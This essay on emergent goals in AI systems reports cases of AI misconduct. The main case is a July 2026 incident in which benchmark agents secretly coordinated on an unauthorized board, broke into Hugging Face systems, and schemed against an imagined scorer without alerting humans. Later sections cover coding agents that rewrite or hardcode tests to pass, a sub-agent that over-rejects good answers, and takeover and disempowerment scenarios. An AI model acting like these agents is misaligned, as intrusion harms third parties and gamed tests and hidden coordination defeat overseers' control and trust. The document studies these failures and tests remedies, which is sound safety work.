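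The simulated people saw only the messages, so a false claim carried no risk for the model. Boudry and Friederich's comparison with airlines is weakest in this situation, because the buyer can't see the danger. A fairer test of competition would let customers discover false claims and avoid the seller next time. Even in the existing experiment, the training rewarded audience approval throughout, so the extra deception is a side effect of a badly chosen proxy and does not show that the models had come to pursue deception as a goal.

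### Agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. In each task, the agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a piece of data called a flag, which proves that the attack worked. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but many of them found a way to leave messages for one another. Some then broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

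Two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research conducted an investigation at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorized message board, and they count more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

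Impossible tasks contributed heavily to the agents' use of the message board. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board when they had more time to work.

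Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flags without completing the tasks. Under their instructions, only the intended flaw would count, and they expected the scorer to check the record of their work. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags. But they spent days looking for ways to deceive the check they imagined, and that work led to the attack.

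Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined the attack. An agent could give more than one.

| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
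| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents joined the attack mainly to understand the scorer, and about 30 mainly to find solutions or records. OpenAI's technical report instead describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, and Fortune (2026) had given a similar account in July. Wijk and colleagues' figures are better evidence of the agents' motives because they come from the agents' reasoning as they joined, although the investigators did not have time to check carefully how they had sorted the agents by motive. Either way, the agents were trying to get a passing score.

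### A gamed score, a copied habit or a group goal?

Proxy gaming explains how the attack began. OpenAI wanted to know whether its models could exploit a particular flaw, and the agents pursued a passing score by other means. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks." One agent wrote that the user had authorized only the target server, and many others recognized that the attack was out of scope. Unlike the boat in CoastRunners, the agents had read written instructions against what they were doing.

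At least one coordinator also seems to have treated the attack as a means to an end. This agent had given out hundreds of assignments before the attack, and it treated access to Hugging Face as a possible route to the programs in its own tasks. When other agents found no connection, it appeared to lose interest. We would expect this if breaking into Hugging Face was still a subgoal, but the agent's record ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

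But an agent that cared only about its own score would not damage it to help others. Some agents agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their own results so that the rest could learn how the scoring worked. In most of the examples, the agents had little time left or believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One reasoned that its "own utility" was "maybe already near zero." Another called off an experiment after calculating that it would put its own task at too much risk. The agents that sacrificed their results therefore often had little to lose, but that does not explain why they did it, since an agent that expects to fail gains nothing by helping.

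A shared tendency to cooperate would explain it. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran the same internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI's review of earlier training found that some agents had learned to improvise ways to communicate and that training had reinforced this. In one of the main model's training runs, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed fairly level, but its more serious forms increased sharply. Agents also probed systems without permission more often, and training sometimes rewarded them for it.

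An accidental experiment supports this explanation. On July 6, OpenAI replaced the system that held the agents' earlier message board and, by its own account, erased all the messages. The tests restarted the next day, and by July 8 agents were exchanging messages again. The new agents could not read the old board, so no instruction or plan on it can have caused this. The same kind of model, given the same kind of tasks, was evidently enough. However, OpenAI had trained the main model during a period when agents were using an unauthorized board, so the model may have learned the habit in training and kept it after the messages were erased.

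Other inventions also appeared more than once. Two agents, about five hours apart, separately thought of giving themselves a mailbox. If copies of a model tend to have the same idea in the same situation, hundreds of agents can seem to share a plan when each has reached the same conclusion alone.

The agents also influenced one another. About 20 percent of those on the board were taking part in the attack when one of them reported a breakthrough, and the share later rose above 90 percent. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the single coordinator. OpenAI names messages from other agents as one cause of the incident, along with impossible tasks and persistence.

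The group also developed rules that nobody had given it, and these sometimes restrained it. An agent could veto a plan or ask others to hold off. One agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. Both agents were using a system that agents had broken into. In the records that Wijk and colleagues searched, between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none tried to. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead.

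These rules and handovers are the best evidence for an emergent group goal. An agent whose time was running out passed its notes to a successor, so the project could outlive its members. But most members had their own reason to continue, because each wanted to pass a similar test and expected the same obstacle. A goal belongs to the group in a stronger sense if it survives when those reasons disappear, which the incident did not test. Activity dropped after a large share of the agents, including every important coordinator of the attack, stopped running on July 12. Hugging Face locked out the rest a day later.

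The most plausible explanation combines proxy gaming with a learned habit of cooperating. The score gave the agents a motive to cheat, the habit led them to help one another, and the message board let them combine many small attempts into one large attack. The reported events can be explained without assuming that the group had a goal of its own.

How training produced the habit is less certain. OpenAI limited the outside investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, excluded the origin of the behavior, and could remove confidential information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say the removals did not affect their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They could not run the main model, and they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, although other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. Nobody outside OpenAI has checked its account of the training.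 According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to be able to ask whether particular training runs reinforced such behavior.

OpenAI has since found that agents on ExploitGym can become more than 100 times less likely to break into other systems when they run with the instructions and software that its customers use. The AI fund managers in Arike and colleagues' study also drifted far less when their prompt stated the goal strictly. So a habit learned in training may depend heavily on the situation. A developer could measure how much by repeating the test in a sealed copy of the environment. Some agents would have a message board and others would not, and some in each group would learn in advance that nobody would check how they had obtained the flag. If the score was the main motive, the agents that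 knew this should submit the flag and stop, even if they could see hundreds of others carrying on.

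## Can a system pursue a goal that nobody in it holds?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face behaved in some ways like a group with a goal, although their individual reasons were enough to explain the attack. Whether the group also had a goal depends partly on what counts as having one. Some writers consider only what a system does, while others also look for something inside it, such as a requirement that guides its decisions or a way of forming joint judgments.

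### Reading a purpose from behavior

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who worked on cybernetics (the study of control and feedback), coined the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does." He saw no point in claiming that a system has a purpose it constantly fails to achieve. Donella Meadows similarly advised people to watch a system for a while and deduce its purpose from its behavior instead of its stated goals.

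The philosopher Daniel Dennett worked out a more careful version in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). We take the intentional stance toward a thing when we assume it has certain beliefs and desires, work out what a rational agent with them would do, and expect the thing to do that. Dennett held that anything we can reliably predict in this way really does have those beliefs and desires. He saw that this might attribute beliefs and desires to too many things. We could correctly predict that a lectern will stay where it is by assuming it wants to. But we already expect heavy furniture to stay put, so the desire adds nothing to our predictions.

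A thermostat with a lamp near its sensor shows how Beer and Dennett differ. Suppose the dial is set to 20 degrees, but the lamp warms the sensor and the room stays at 16. Taken literally, Beer's slogan implies that the thermostat's purpose is to keep the room at 16. Dennett can say that the thermostat aims at 20 and has a false belief about the room's temperature. This description correctly predicts that the room will warm up if someone moves the lamp.

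The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander criticized Beer's slogan in 2025 with examples of failure and side effects. A cancer hospital may cure two-thirds of its patients, but its purpose is to cure as many as it can. New York's buses emit a lot of carbon dioxide, but their purpose is to carry passengers. His follow-up, *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, adds that knowing a system's purpose can help predict its behavior even when the system doesn't achieve that purpose. Iran's intelligence service keeps failing to stop Israeli infiltration, but someone who knows it is trying to will expect it to question security staff and intercept messages, which someone who had ruled out that aim would have no reason to expect. Dennett could accept all of this argument against Beer.

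Alexander also points out that the slogan doesn't specify which system or which effect to look at. A government office for affordable housing may make homes slightly cheaper while zoning rules, environmental laws and investors make them much more expensive. Anyone who calls the rise in prices "the" purpose has chosen one effect of many and assigned it to a system with no clear boundary.

One of his readers defended Beer as a consultant whose clients kept excusing failed systems by restating their good intentions. On this reading, people who continue a system after they know its results have accepted those results as its purpose. This is a fair complaint about excuses, but accepting a result is different from aiming at it. The hospital's staff know that a third of their patients will not recover, without aiming for that result. We would have reason to suspect another purpose if they turned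 down a better treatment that cost no more.

### Looking inside the organization

Herbert Simon's *On the Concept of Organizational Goal* (1964) argues that a manager usually has to find a course of action that meets many requirements at once, and that the whole set of requirements has a better claim to be the goal than any one of them. The requirements come with the role, and the person in the role may apply them for reasons of their own, such as a salary. A hospital's purchasing officer can insist on sterile instruments every day without caring about patients. So for Simon, an organization can have a goal that nobody in it personally wants, as long as people use it in their decisions.

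His account also suggests that an observer could think an organization's goal has changed when the organization has only reached a limit. Suppose a hospital has $50 million, each treatment costs $10,000, and 4,000 people need one. The hospital treats everyone and rarely discusses money. The next year 6,000 people need treatment, but the hospital can afford only 5,000, and its managers talk about the budget all day. The requirements are the same as before, but because the budget now limits what the hospital can do, it may look as if the budget has displaced the patients.

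Christian List and Philip Pettit set a stricter standard in *Group Agency* (2011), where an agent must represent how things are, have motivations about how things should be, and act to close the gap. A group agent must also keep its judgments reasonably consistent, which can make them differ from its members' judgments. For example, a hospital board might agree to close a department only if three conditions hold, while its members disagree about which ones do.

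| | The department loses money | Another hospital can take the patients | Closure is legal | Close it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second member | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority on each question | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes directly on closure, the department stays open. But if it votes on each condition and then does what the answers imply, it closes the department, although every member thinks it should stay open. A group can therefore adopt an aim that all its members reject. The aim still comes from the members, who cast every vote. It will last only as long as they feel bound by their procedure, because any of them can point out that nobody wants the closure.

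The thermostat easily passes Simon's test, since its setting governs when it switches the heating on. It also meets List and Pettit's basic conditions, but only minimally, with one measurement, one setting and one action. It has no set of judgments to keep consistent.

### A society that keeps an epidemic steady

The example of the COVID-19 reproduction number, R, comes from the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who suggested in 2023 that society had seemed to have a "goal" of keeping R close to 1. Hendrycks was a doctoral student in Steinhardt's lab.

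An R near 1 is partly a matter of arithmetic. Each round of infection multiplies the number of cases by R, so a disease that persists at a steady level must have an R that averages about 1, whatever the reason. Steinhardt's explanation says more than this, because it has people adjusting their caution to the number of cases. A simple model, with invented numbers and no immunity, is

R = r / (1 + c/1000)

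Here c is the current number of cases and r is what R would be if nobody took precautions. If r is 2, the epidemic settles at 1,000 cases, where R is 1. Suppose a mask rule reduces r to 1.5.

| Rounds after the rule | R if people relax | Cases if people relax | Cases if people stay as careful as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 750 | 750 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 643 | 563 |
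| 5 | 0.98 | 535 | 237 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 504 | 56 |

If people relax, R returns to 1, but the rule has still halved the number of cases. An official who tracked only R would think the rule had stopped working. In the model, Steinhardt's claim that such policies were ineffective is true of their lasting effect on R, but only partly true of their effect on infections.

The model also shows a limit to describing an R of 1 as a society's goal. Suppose a vaccine reduces r to 0.8. Even if everyone abandons all precautions, R stays below 1 and the disease dies out. An agent that wanted an R of 1 would look for another way to spread the virus, but nobody expects a society to do that.

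This society has a purpose by Meadows's standard but not by Simon's, because people were deciding whether it felt safe to see their friends, and an R of 1 played no part in those decisions. It also fails List and Pettit's test, since the public had no procedure for forming a joint judgment about R. Alexander accepts that Meadows's usage can make sense for a system with no designer and no people in it, but he thinks "purpose" is the wrong word for outcomes such as an arms race that neither country wants.

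The word "goal" matters less than what someone can predict with it. A claim about an emergent goal is informative if it specifies the outcome beforehand and predicts how the system will respond to a disturbance that nobody has yet observed. Steinhardt's example meets this standard because it predicts that R will climb back after a new rule. It doesn't meet the stronger standard of predicting that the system will find new means when the old ones stop working. Someone who names the goal only after seeing the outcome, and would have named a different goal after a different outcome, has only redescribed what happened. Gall's axiom that systems put their own goals first has this problem until someone specifies those goals and what would count against the axiom.

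### Does a bad outcome need a misaligned agent?

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch argued that AI could destroy humanity without any single person or system being responsible. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and different people can lead along the way. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, says it applies where roles and the structure of a market explain the outcome better than facts about particular firms.

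Everyone in the group wants to eat at the restaurant, so it isn't an example of a goal that nobody holds. Critch's main story comes closer. Companies adopt software that manages staff better than people can, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, too fast for banks and regulators to follow. People enjoy very cheap goods for a while, but eventually production uses up the farmland, water and oxygen people need. The story ends the same way in two other versions, one where the software replaces engineers before managers and one where the banks automate themselves and keep the companies' business.

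Critch blames competitive pressure to produce, which he describes as a control loop that favors faster methods no matter who uses them. He avoids calling this process an agent, but he considers explanations in terms of agents and processes compatible, just as chemical and biological explanations of the human body are. The three stories make his idea clear, but he chose their endings, so they aren't evidence that real economies are robust in this way.

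The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that the story does need misaligned systems. Competition can force companies to produce and invest as much as possible, but it doesn't determine what happens to the proceeds. An AI manager aligned with its shareholders would compete as hard as any other and then use the profits as they wished. It would also warn the board of the danger while there was still time to act.

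Critch answered that the boards would give up this protection themselves. At first an AI manager consults its board often. When rivals speed up, the board tells it to stop doing so, although the manager warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer a general slowdown, but the boards fail to agree on one. Christiano considered such a manager a standard example of misalignment, because it keeps the board satisfied from day to day while moving further from what the board really wants.

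Some of this disagreement is about the word "aligned." Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and warns against rounding "nearly aligned" up to "aligned," since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. That calculation matters if a single failure would ruin everything. A manager that makes one bad decision in 10,000 will make about 100 in a million. A company can survive those if the board can reverse them and they don't all push the company in the same direction.

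Christiano and Critch also disagree about how large an advantage a company gains by ignoring human values. Christiano imagines an investor who saves 95 percent of her income in a world where the average is 99 percent. He estimates that her share of the world's wealth will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the savings rate, her share falls by about a third, and she is nearly 7,000 times richer than before. Critch accepts that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but thinks that companies that ignored human values could gain a decisive lead early on. Neither offers data on the size of the advantage.

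In the same discussion, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that a few governments control enough of the world economy to force a slowdown, and that aligned advisers would warn them in time. Critch still saw at least a 10 percent chance that two or more cultures would race each other into human extinction this century, compared with about 3 percent for a takeover by a single system.

Critch is right that a bad outcome doesn't require a misaligned agent, as the example of the twelve towns that each built a polluting plant shows. If every town had a perfectly loyal adviser but the towns couldn't make a binding agreement, each adviser would recommend building, and every town would end up with a welfare of −0.2. But the advisers would know that five plants, with the benefits and harms shared equally, would give each town about 0.2, so they would have a strong reason to negotiate. It is much harder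 to explain why loyal, well-informed advisers would let the towns continue until everyone died, and on that point Christiano and Shulman have the better argument.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI takes over more of what they do. It argues that this loss could become permanent without any sudden jump in AI capabilities or any obvious misalignment. One reason it gives is that governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on people's work and taxes. In the terms Hubinger and colleagues use for networks, such institutions are instrumentally aligned with the public. If AI did the work, these institutions could stop serving people without any change in their goals.

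The post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the convincing versions of this story either rely on misaligned AI or leave a small group of people in power. People may lose their wages, but owners of capital will still receive income, which they can spend on the culture they prefer, and governments can tax what AI systems earn. With truthful AI advisers, the few dozen people who control the leading states and AI companies would see their own loss of power coming and could agree to prevent it. The post says everyone could lose power even after researchers solve the technical problem of alignment, but its rough guess is that this is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

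This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but it leaves most people no better off. Owning capital also gives someone control only while courts and police enforce the ownership, and AI systems might be doing that work too. The post assumes these systems would be aligned, and it gives more weight to a middle case where they don't seek power but flatter their users and play down long-term risks.

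In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a coauthor said that even giving every person a fully aligned AI representative might not solve problems that require cooperation. The coauthor was unsure, and said it depended on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. AI diplomats might end an arms race between neighboring regions, or they might compete to be the first to make a threat they couldn't take back. Critch and Shulman also disagree on this question, and more work on aligning single systems would not answer it.

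Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes the paper for leaving out resistance. He argues that it includes feedback that increases the danger but none that limits it. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who holds that a new technology makes things possible but people decide whether to pursue them. People who expect to lose their jobs or influence may organize, change the law or refuse to use the technology, and these conflicts could lead to a very different outcome.

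The epidemic gives Jedlička some support, since people became more careful as cases rose, without anyone organizing them. But they could see the case counts, and each could reduce their own risk by staying home. A slow loss of influence is harder to notice and harder to escape alone. Strikes would also lose their force if employers no longer needed the strikers. Jedlička shows that the scenario omits something important, but he doesn't show that the resistance would succeed.

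### Departments have interests and neurons don't

The people in a department have salaries, careers and opinions about the budget, while an artificial neuron is a small calculation. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) uses Aristotle's distinction between the purpose of an artifact, which comes from its makers and users, and the natures its materials keep. A bed is for sleeping in, but its wood can still burn. By the same reasoning, people who join an organization keep their own aims, which may conflict with its purpose. Silicon also keeps its nature, but conducting electricity does not conflict with a network's task.

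Ordinary training makes the difference larger. In its simplest form, it changes each weight w by

Δw = −η × ∂L/∂w

where L is the network's total error and η is the step size. All the weights have the same L. A department can win a bigger budget even when this hurts the company, but if some weights change in a way that increases the total error, training tends to change them back. The network has no separate account from which one part could pay itself.

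Steinhardt anticipated this objection and gave two answers. The first is that groups of neurons within a network could acquire agency and a tendency to preserve themselves. He compares them to the compulsions of people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who find reasons to give in to a compulsion and sometimes resist treatment for it. He regards a compulsion as a sub-agent in the brain, and reasons that artificial networks might contain sub-agents too.

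That comparison is weaker evidence than he suggests. Someone who washes her hands whenever she feels anxious never finds out that nothing bad would have happened if she hadn't, so the habit can persist without a sub-agent that wants to survive. There is no clear example in the networks examined so far either. The Sokoban network stores its plans in specialized channels, but these serve the task that the researchers rewarded.

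Parts of a network can still compete in a weaker sense. In the Rescorla-Wagner model of the coin game, the end of the level crowded out the coin as a cue, but it did not act to keep that role when the training levels changed. Parts with different training signals can also learn different proxies, as the part that chose the agent's actions and the part that estimated its future reward did in CoinRun. This is the closest parallel to two departments, although neither part acted to displace the other.

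Steinhardt's second answer is that a network is part of a larger system that does contain agents, such as users, other AI systems and companies. If writing assistants make one style of prose easier to produce, that style could become dominant. People would get used to it, and it would be hard to change even if nobody had chosen it.

This is the better answer, because it doesn't require neurons to have interests. It also changes the claim, since the style would emerge from people and software together and would not be evidence of goals inside the network. Fourie describes AI systems as layers, from hardware to models to services to institutions, and says that people impose purposes at each layer, which can conflict. A conflict between a company that sells a service and its users is much easier to establish than one between two groups of neurons.

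Steinhardt's evidence for goals inside the models of 2023 was thin. He mentioned Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that tried to convince one user that the year was 2022 and to persuade a journalist to leave his wife. Sydney argued for particular outcomes only within single conversations, and a model that had slipped into playing a character would have done the same. Steinhardt wrote that emergent goals and resistance to change were not yet common in deep networks, though he expected them to arise.

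The objection about neurons is weaker against Hendrycks's main argument, which concerns AI agents that delegate parts of a task to other agents. These agents can plan and act, and they may have learned different aims in training. But they don't automatically have the interests of a department head. A copy of a model that runs for an hour and then shuts down has no career to protect, and it has a stake in its budget only if its training or instructions have given it one.

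## What does each account predict, and what remedy does it suggest?

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to make its billing software reliable. The agent works with a test suite, automated checks that run parts of the program and compare the results with the expected ones. Three months later every test passes, but customers still get wrong invoices. The agent has rewritten some tests and, for others, added code that recognizes the test's input and returns the expected answer.

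The company is invented, but real agents do similar things. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 projects, ranging from a short program that reads data files to the core of an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features but not tests that combined them. They passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that just looked up the answers to the tests.

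Such a gap can also come from honest but poor work, if features that work separately fail together. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided this ambiguity by making tests contradict the written specification and instructing agents to put the specification first, so an agent could pass only by cheating. In one set of tasks, where the expected answer of a single test had been changed, GPT-5 cheated 76 percent of the time. More capable models generally cheated more in these experiments, whereas weaker models had larger gaps in SpecBench, probably because its gaps also reflect a lack of skill.

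### One failure, five explanations

The simplest explanation of the billing case is proxy gaming. The company judges the agent by the share of tests that pass, and the agent maximizes that share. Its goal has not changed, and it might have done the job properly if the company had scored it on correct invoices.

Subgoal displacement among parts requires a division of labor. Suppose the agent splits the job among three sub-agents. One writes code, another keeps the tests passing, and the last approves releases based only on test results. Each does its job, but none of them checks the invoices. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a real failure of this kind, in which a sub-agent that checks answers keeps rejecting good ones. They think it gives too much weight to its own job of approving only answers that are beyond doubt.

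To illustrate intrinsification, suppose instead that the company keeps training the agent and rewards it when customers are satisfied. Passing tests has usually come just before that reward, and eventually it becomes a goal the agent pursues even when no reward follows.

If the cause is mesa-optimization, the agent had the problem before the company began using it. Its developer trained it on programming tasks, which produced a network that searches through possible code changes for those that make the most tests pass. Goal misgeneralization also arises in training, but the term doesn't imply that the network searches. The tests in training were good enough that code that passed them was also reliable. In the company's old billing code, changes can pass the tests without being reliable, and the agent competently pursues passing tests.

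| | What holds the goal | When the gap arises | Would a correct specification have helped? | Must learning continue? | Is the pursuit coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoal displacement among parts | A sub-agent, or the way the work is divided | During the work | Not by itself | No | Within each part, but perhaps not overall |
| Intrinsification | The agent's learned values | After the tests have served as a means for some time | No | Yes, until the means has become an end | Yes |
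| Mesa-optimization | A search process inside the network | In training | Perhaps in training, but not afterwards | No | Yes |
| Goal misgeneralization | The agent's dispositions, in whatever form | In training, though it shows later | No | No | Yes, by definition |
| Proxy gaming | The score that people chose | Before the work starts | Yes | No | Yes, towards the score |

None of these accounts fits an agent that simply breaks down, like the vending agent that spent about 1,300 messages typing the names of its tools. If the billing agent's mistakes differ from run to run and do not help the tests pass, the company should look for an ordinary malfunction first.

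The accounts also overlap. Whether a correct specification would have helped depends on whose specification it is. If the developer rewarded the model for passing tests, an agent that aims to pass tests has learned what the developer rewarded, so the developer chose a bad proxy. The company may have stated its own goal perfectly and still have received an agent with the wrong goal. A mesa-optimizer whose objective matched the intended goal only in training is also a case of goal misgeneralization.

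*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* combines several of the accounts in its lesson on subgoals. It describes two ways an AI system's goal could become distorted. Training might produce "emergent optimizers that pursue subgoals," or an agent might delegate goals to other agents that distort or subvert them. The emergent optimizers are the same thing as mesa-optimizers, and the textbook's discussion of intrinsification is about what a single agent comes to want, so the complex-systems account is only partly non-agentic. The case of the three sub-agents that each do their job while the invoices go wrong is non-agentic, but the case of an agent that has come to value passing tests is not.

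An agent's drift can also have more than one cause. Saebo and colleagues name three likely contributors to drift in their coding agents: values from training, pressure from comments in the code, and the context that builds up during a run.

### Experiments that would separate the accounts

The company can learn more by changing one thing at a time and watching how often the agent cheats. It could stop all training so that the agent's weights no longer change. It could give a fresh copy of the agent faulty tests on its first day, lengthen the task, or replace one component. It could also restate the goal by telling the agent that tests matter only as a way to get correct invoices.

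| | Fix the weights | Faulty tests on the first day | Lengthen the task | Replace one component | Restate the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoal displacement among parts | No effect | Little cheating at first | More cheating | Helps if that part had taken over, but not if its role is the problem | Helps if it changes what each part does |
| Intrinsification | Prevents new drift but keeps old values | Little cheating by a fresh copy | More cheating if the agent keeps learning | A fresh copy helps | Little effect |
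| Mesa-optimization | No effect | Cheating at once | No steady rise | Only a differently trained model helps | Little effect |
| Goal misgeneralization | No effect | Cheating at once | No steady rise | Only a differently trained model helps | Helps if training covered such instructions |
| Proxy gaming | No effect | Cheating once the agent finds a loophole | More loopholes found | No effect | Helps only if the score changes too |

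The first-day test is the easiest to run and probably the most informative. If a fresh copy cheats on 40 of 100 tasks with faulty tests, and the agent with three months of experience cheats on 42, very little of the problem comes from drift. If the fresh copy cheats on only three, something changed during the work, and the company can use the other tests to find out what.

ImpossibleBench resembles a first-day test because its agents begin each task afresh, so months of drift cannot explain their cheating. Some agents might have started honestly and given up after failing, since they could submit up to ten times and learn which tests had failed. But when Zhong and colleagues allowed only one submission, the average cheating rate on a set of realistic software tasks was still 33 percent, compared with 38 percent when they allowed several. Most of the cheating by these models evidently did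 not depend on repeated failure.

Freezing the weights is not a decisive test, because the fund managers that Menon and colleagues studied drifted without any further training. If the billing agent keeps cheating after its training stops, the company should repeat the test after clearing the agent's notes and the record of its work.

The effect of length is harder to interpret. In SpecBench, the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests widens with project size. The 90th-percentile gap grows by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. But larger projects are also harder, and size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.21). Better evidence is that the gap persisted, and sometimes grew, as agents did more work on the same project. That fits proxy gaming, since extra attempts give an agent more chances to find a shortcut, but it also fits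 displacement.

Menon and colleagues compare lengths of the temporary goal more cleanly, because the fund stayed the same. When models took over from GPT-4o mini after a temporary goal of 16 quarters, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning consistently returned to zero drift. After 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 did so consistently.

The same experiments suggest that a new sub-agent may inherit the drift if it reads its predecessor's record, so cheating that continues after a replacement does not prove that the role is at fault. The company would need to test both the old and the new sub-agent, each with the old record and with an empty one. If the new sub-agent cheats even with an empty record, the cause is probably the role, the score or something the two models share from training.

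Restating the goal reduced cheating much more on short programming problems than on more realistic software tasks. For the short problems, Zhong and colleagues wrote several prompts, all of which forbade changes to the tests. GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time with the loosest prompt, which also told it to pass all the tests, and 1 percent of the time with the strictest, which told it to stop and explain if a test was flawed. When the prompt simply left out the order to pass all the tests, GPT-5 and o3 still cheated in more than 85 percent of cases. On the more realistic tasks, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's cheating only from 66 to 54 percent.

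A few sentences were enough to stop this behavior on the short problems, so passing tests was not GPT-5's overriding goal. The results on the larger tasks are harder to explain, because they could come from a strong learned preference for passing tests or from the model losing track of one instruction among many files.

None of the five tests can distinguish mesa-optimization from goal misgeneralization that involves no search, because the two predict nearly the same behavior. To tell them apart, researchers would have to look inside the network, as they did with the Sokoban player, and check whether it compares possible code changes by how many tests each would pass.

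### A way to report a faulty test

An agent that can't pass a faulty test honestly may cheat because it has no other way to finish the job. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight models nine programming problems with faulty tests. Some agents received a written policy against cheating, a tool for reporting a faulty test to an independent authority, or both. Cheating meant changing the test files or writing the expected answers into the code.

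| What the agent received | Attempts in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction not to cheat | 16.9% |
| The reporting tool | 15.0% |
| The written policy | 9.7% |
| The tool and the policy | 5.3% |

In Gomez's statistical model, the tool alone divides the odds of cheating by 2.1 and the policy alone divides them by 4.1. Together they divide the odds by 9.2, close to 8.8, the product of their separate effects, so each seems to help about as much with the other as without it. Six of the eight models stopped cheating entirely when they had both, and the two that still cheated were Gemini models.

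The tool's success suggests that the six models that stopped cheating were probably trying to finish the job and took an honest way out when they had one. An agent that had come to value passing tests for its own sake, whether through intrinsification or earlier training, would have no reason to report a fault and leave the test failing. The Hugging Face attack also grew out of tasks that agents could not finish honestly, which supports the same explanation.

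The reports were also useful to their recipients, because 99.4 percent correctly identified the defect. Gomez detected no loss in performance. The agents solved 50.6 percent of the problems with no extra help and 52.5 percent with the tool and the policy, though the uncertainty is wide enough to include a loss of about five points. Gomez also chose models that had cheated at least 8 percent of the time without help. Choosing models for a high starting rate tends to exaggerate any later fall in cheating, although probably not enough to explain one this large.

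Zhong and colleagues found similar results on their realistic tasks. When agents could stop and flag a problem for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12, with a relatively small drop in ordinary performance. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

### Reminders and better training

If an agent loses its goal as its record grows, the obvious remedy is to repeat the goal. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, tested this in conversations with three older open models. At each turn they measured how far the model's probabilities for the next words differed from those of GPT-4.1, which served as the reference. They then fitted a line to the change in this divergence, D:

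change in D = a + bD

If b is negative, D rises when it is below −a/b and falls when it is above, so it settles at that level. With invented values of 10.2 for a and −0.5 for b, it settles at 20.4. Dongre and colleagues estimated a level of 20.4 for the smallest Llama model without reminders, and 17.6 with reminders of the goal at two points in the conversation. Another language model also rated the answers higher with reminders, but in some cases the drift later resumed.

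They conclude that drift levels off instead of growing without limit. The conversations were too short to establish this, since one task lasted only eight turns. Random variation also tends to make b negative, because an unusually high measurement is likely to be followed by a lower one. Much of the divergence was present from the early turns, so it partly reflects differences between Llama and GPT-4.1. The evidence that reminders help is more convincing, and adding them takes almost no effort.

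Clearer instructions can help in a similar way. *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026) studied three open models that took shortcuts on programming tasks, such as copying a repair from the project's history. Explicitly telling the models to build original solutions sharply reduced the shortcuts, with little loss of ability. The paper also warns that instructions cannot replace strictly isolating models from the answers.

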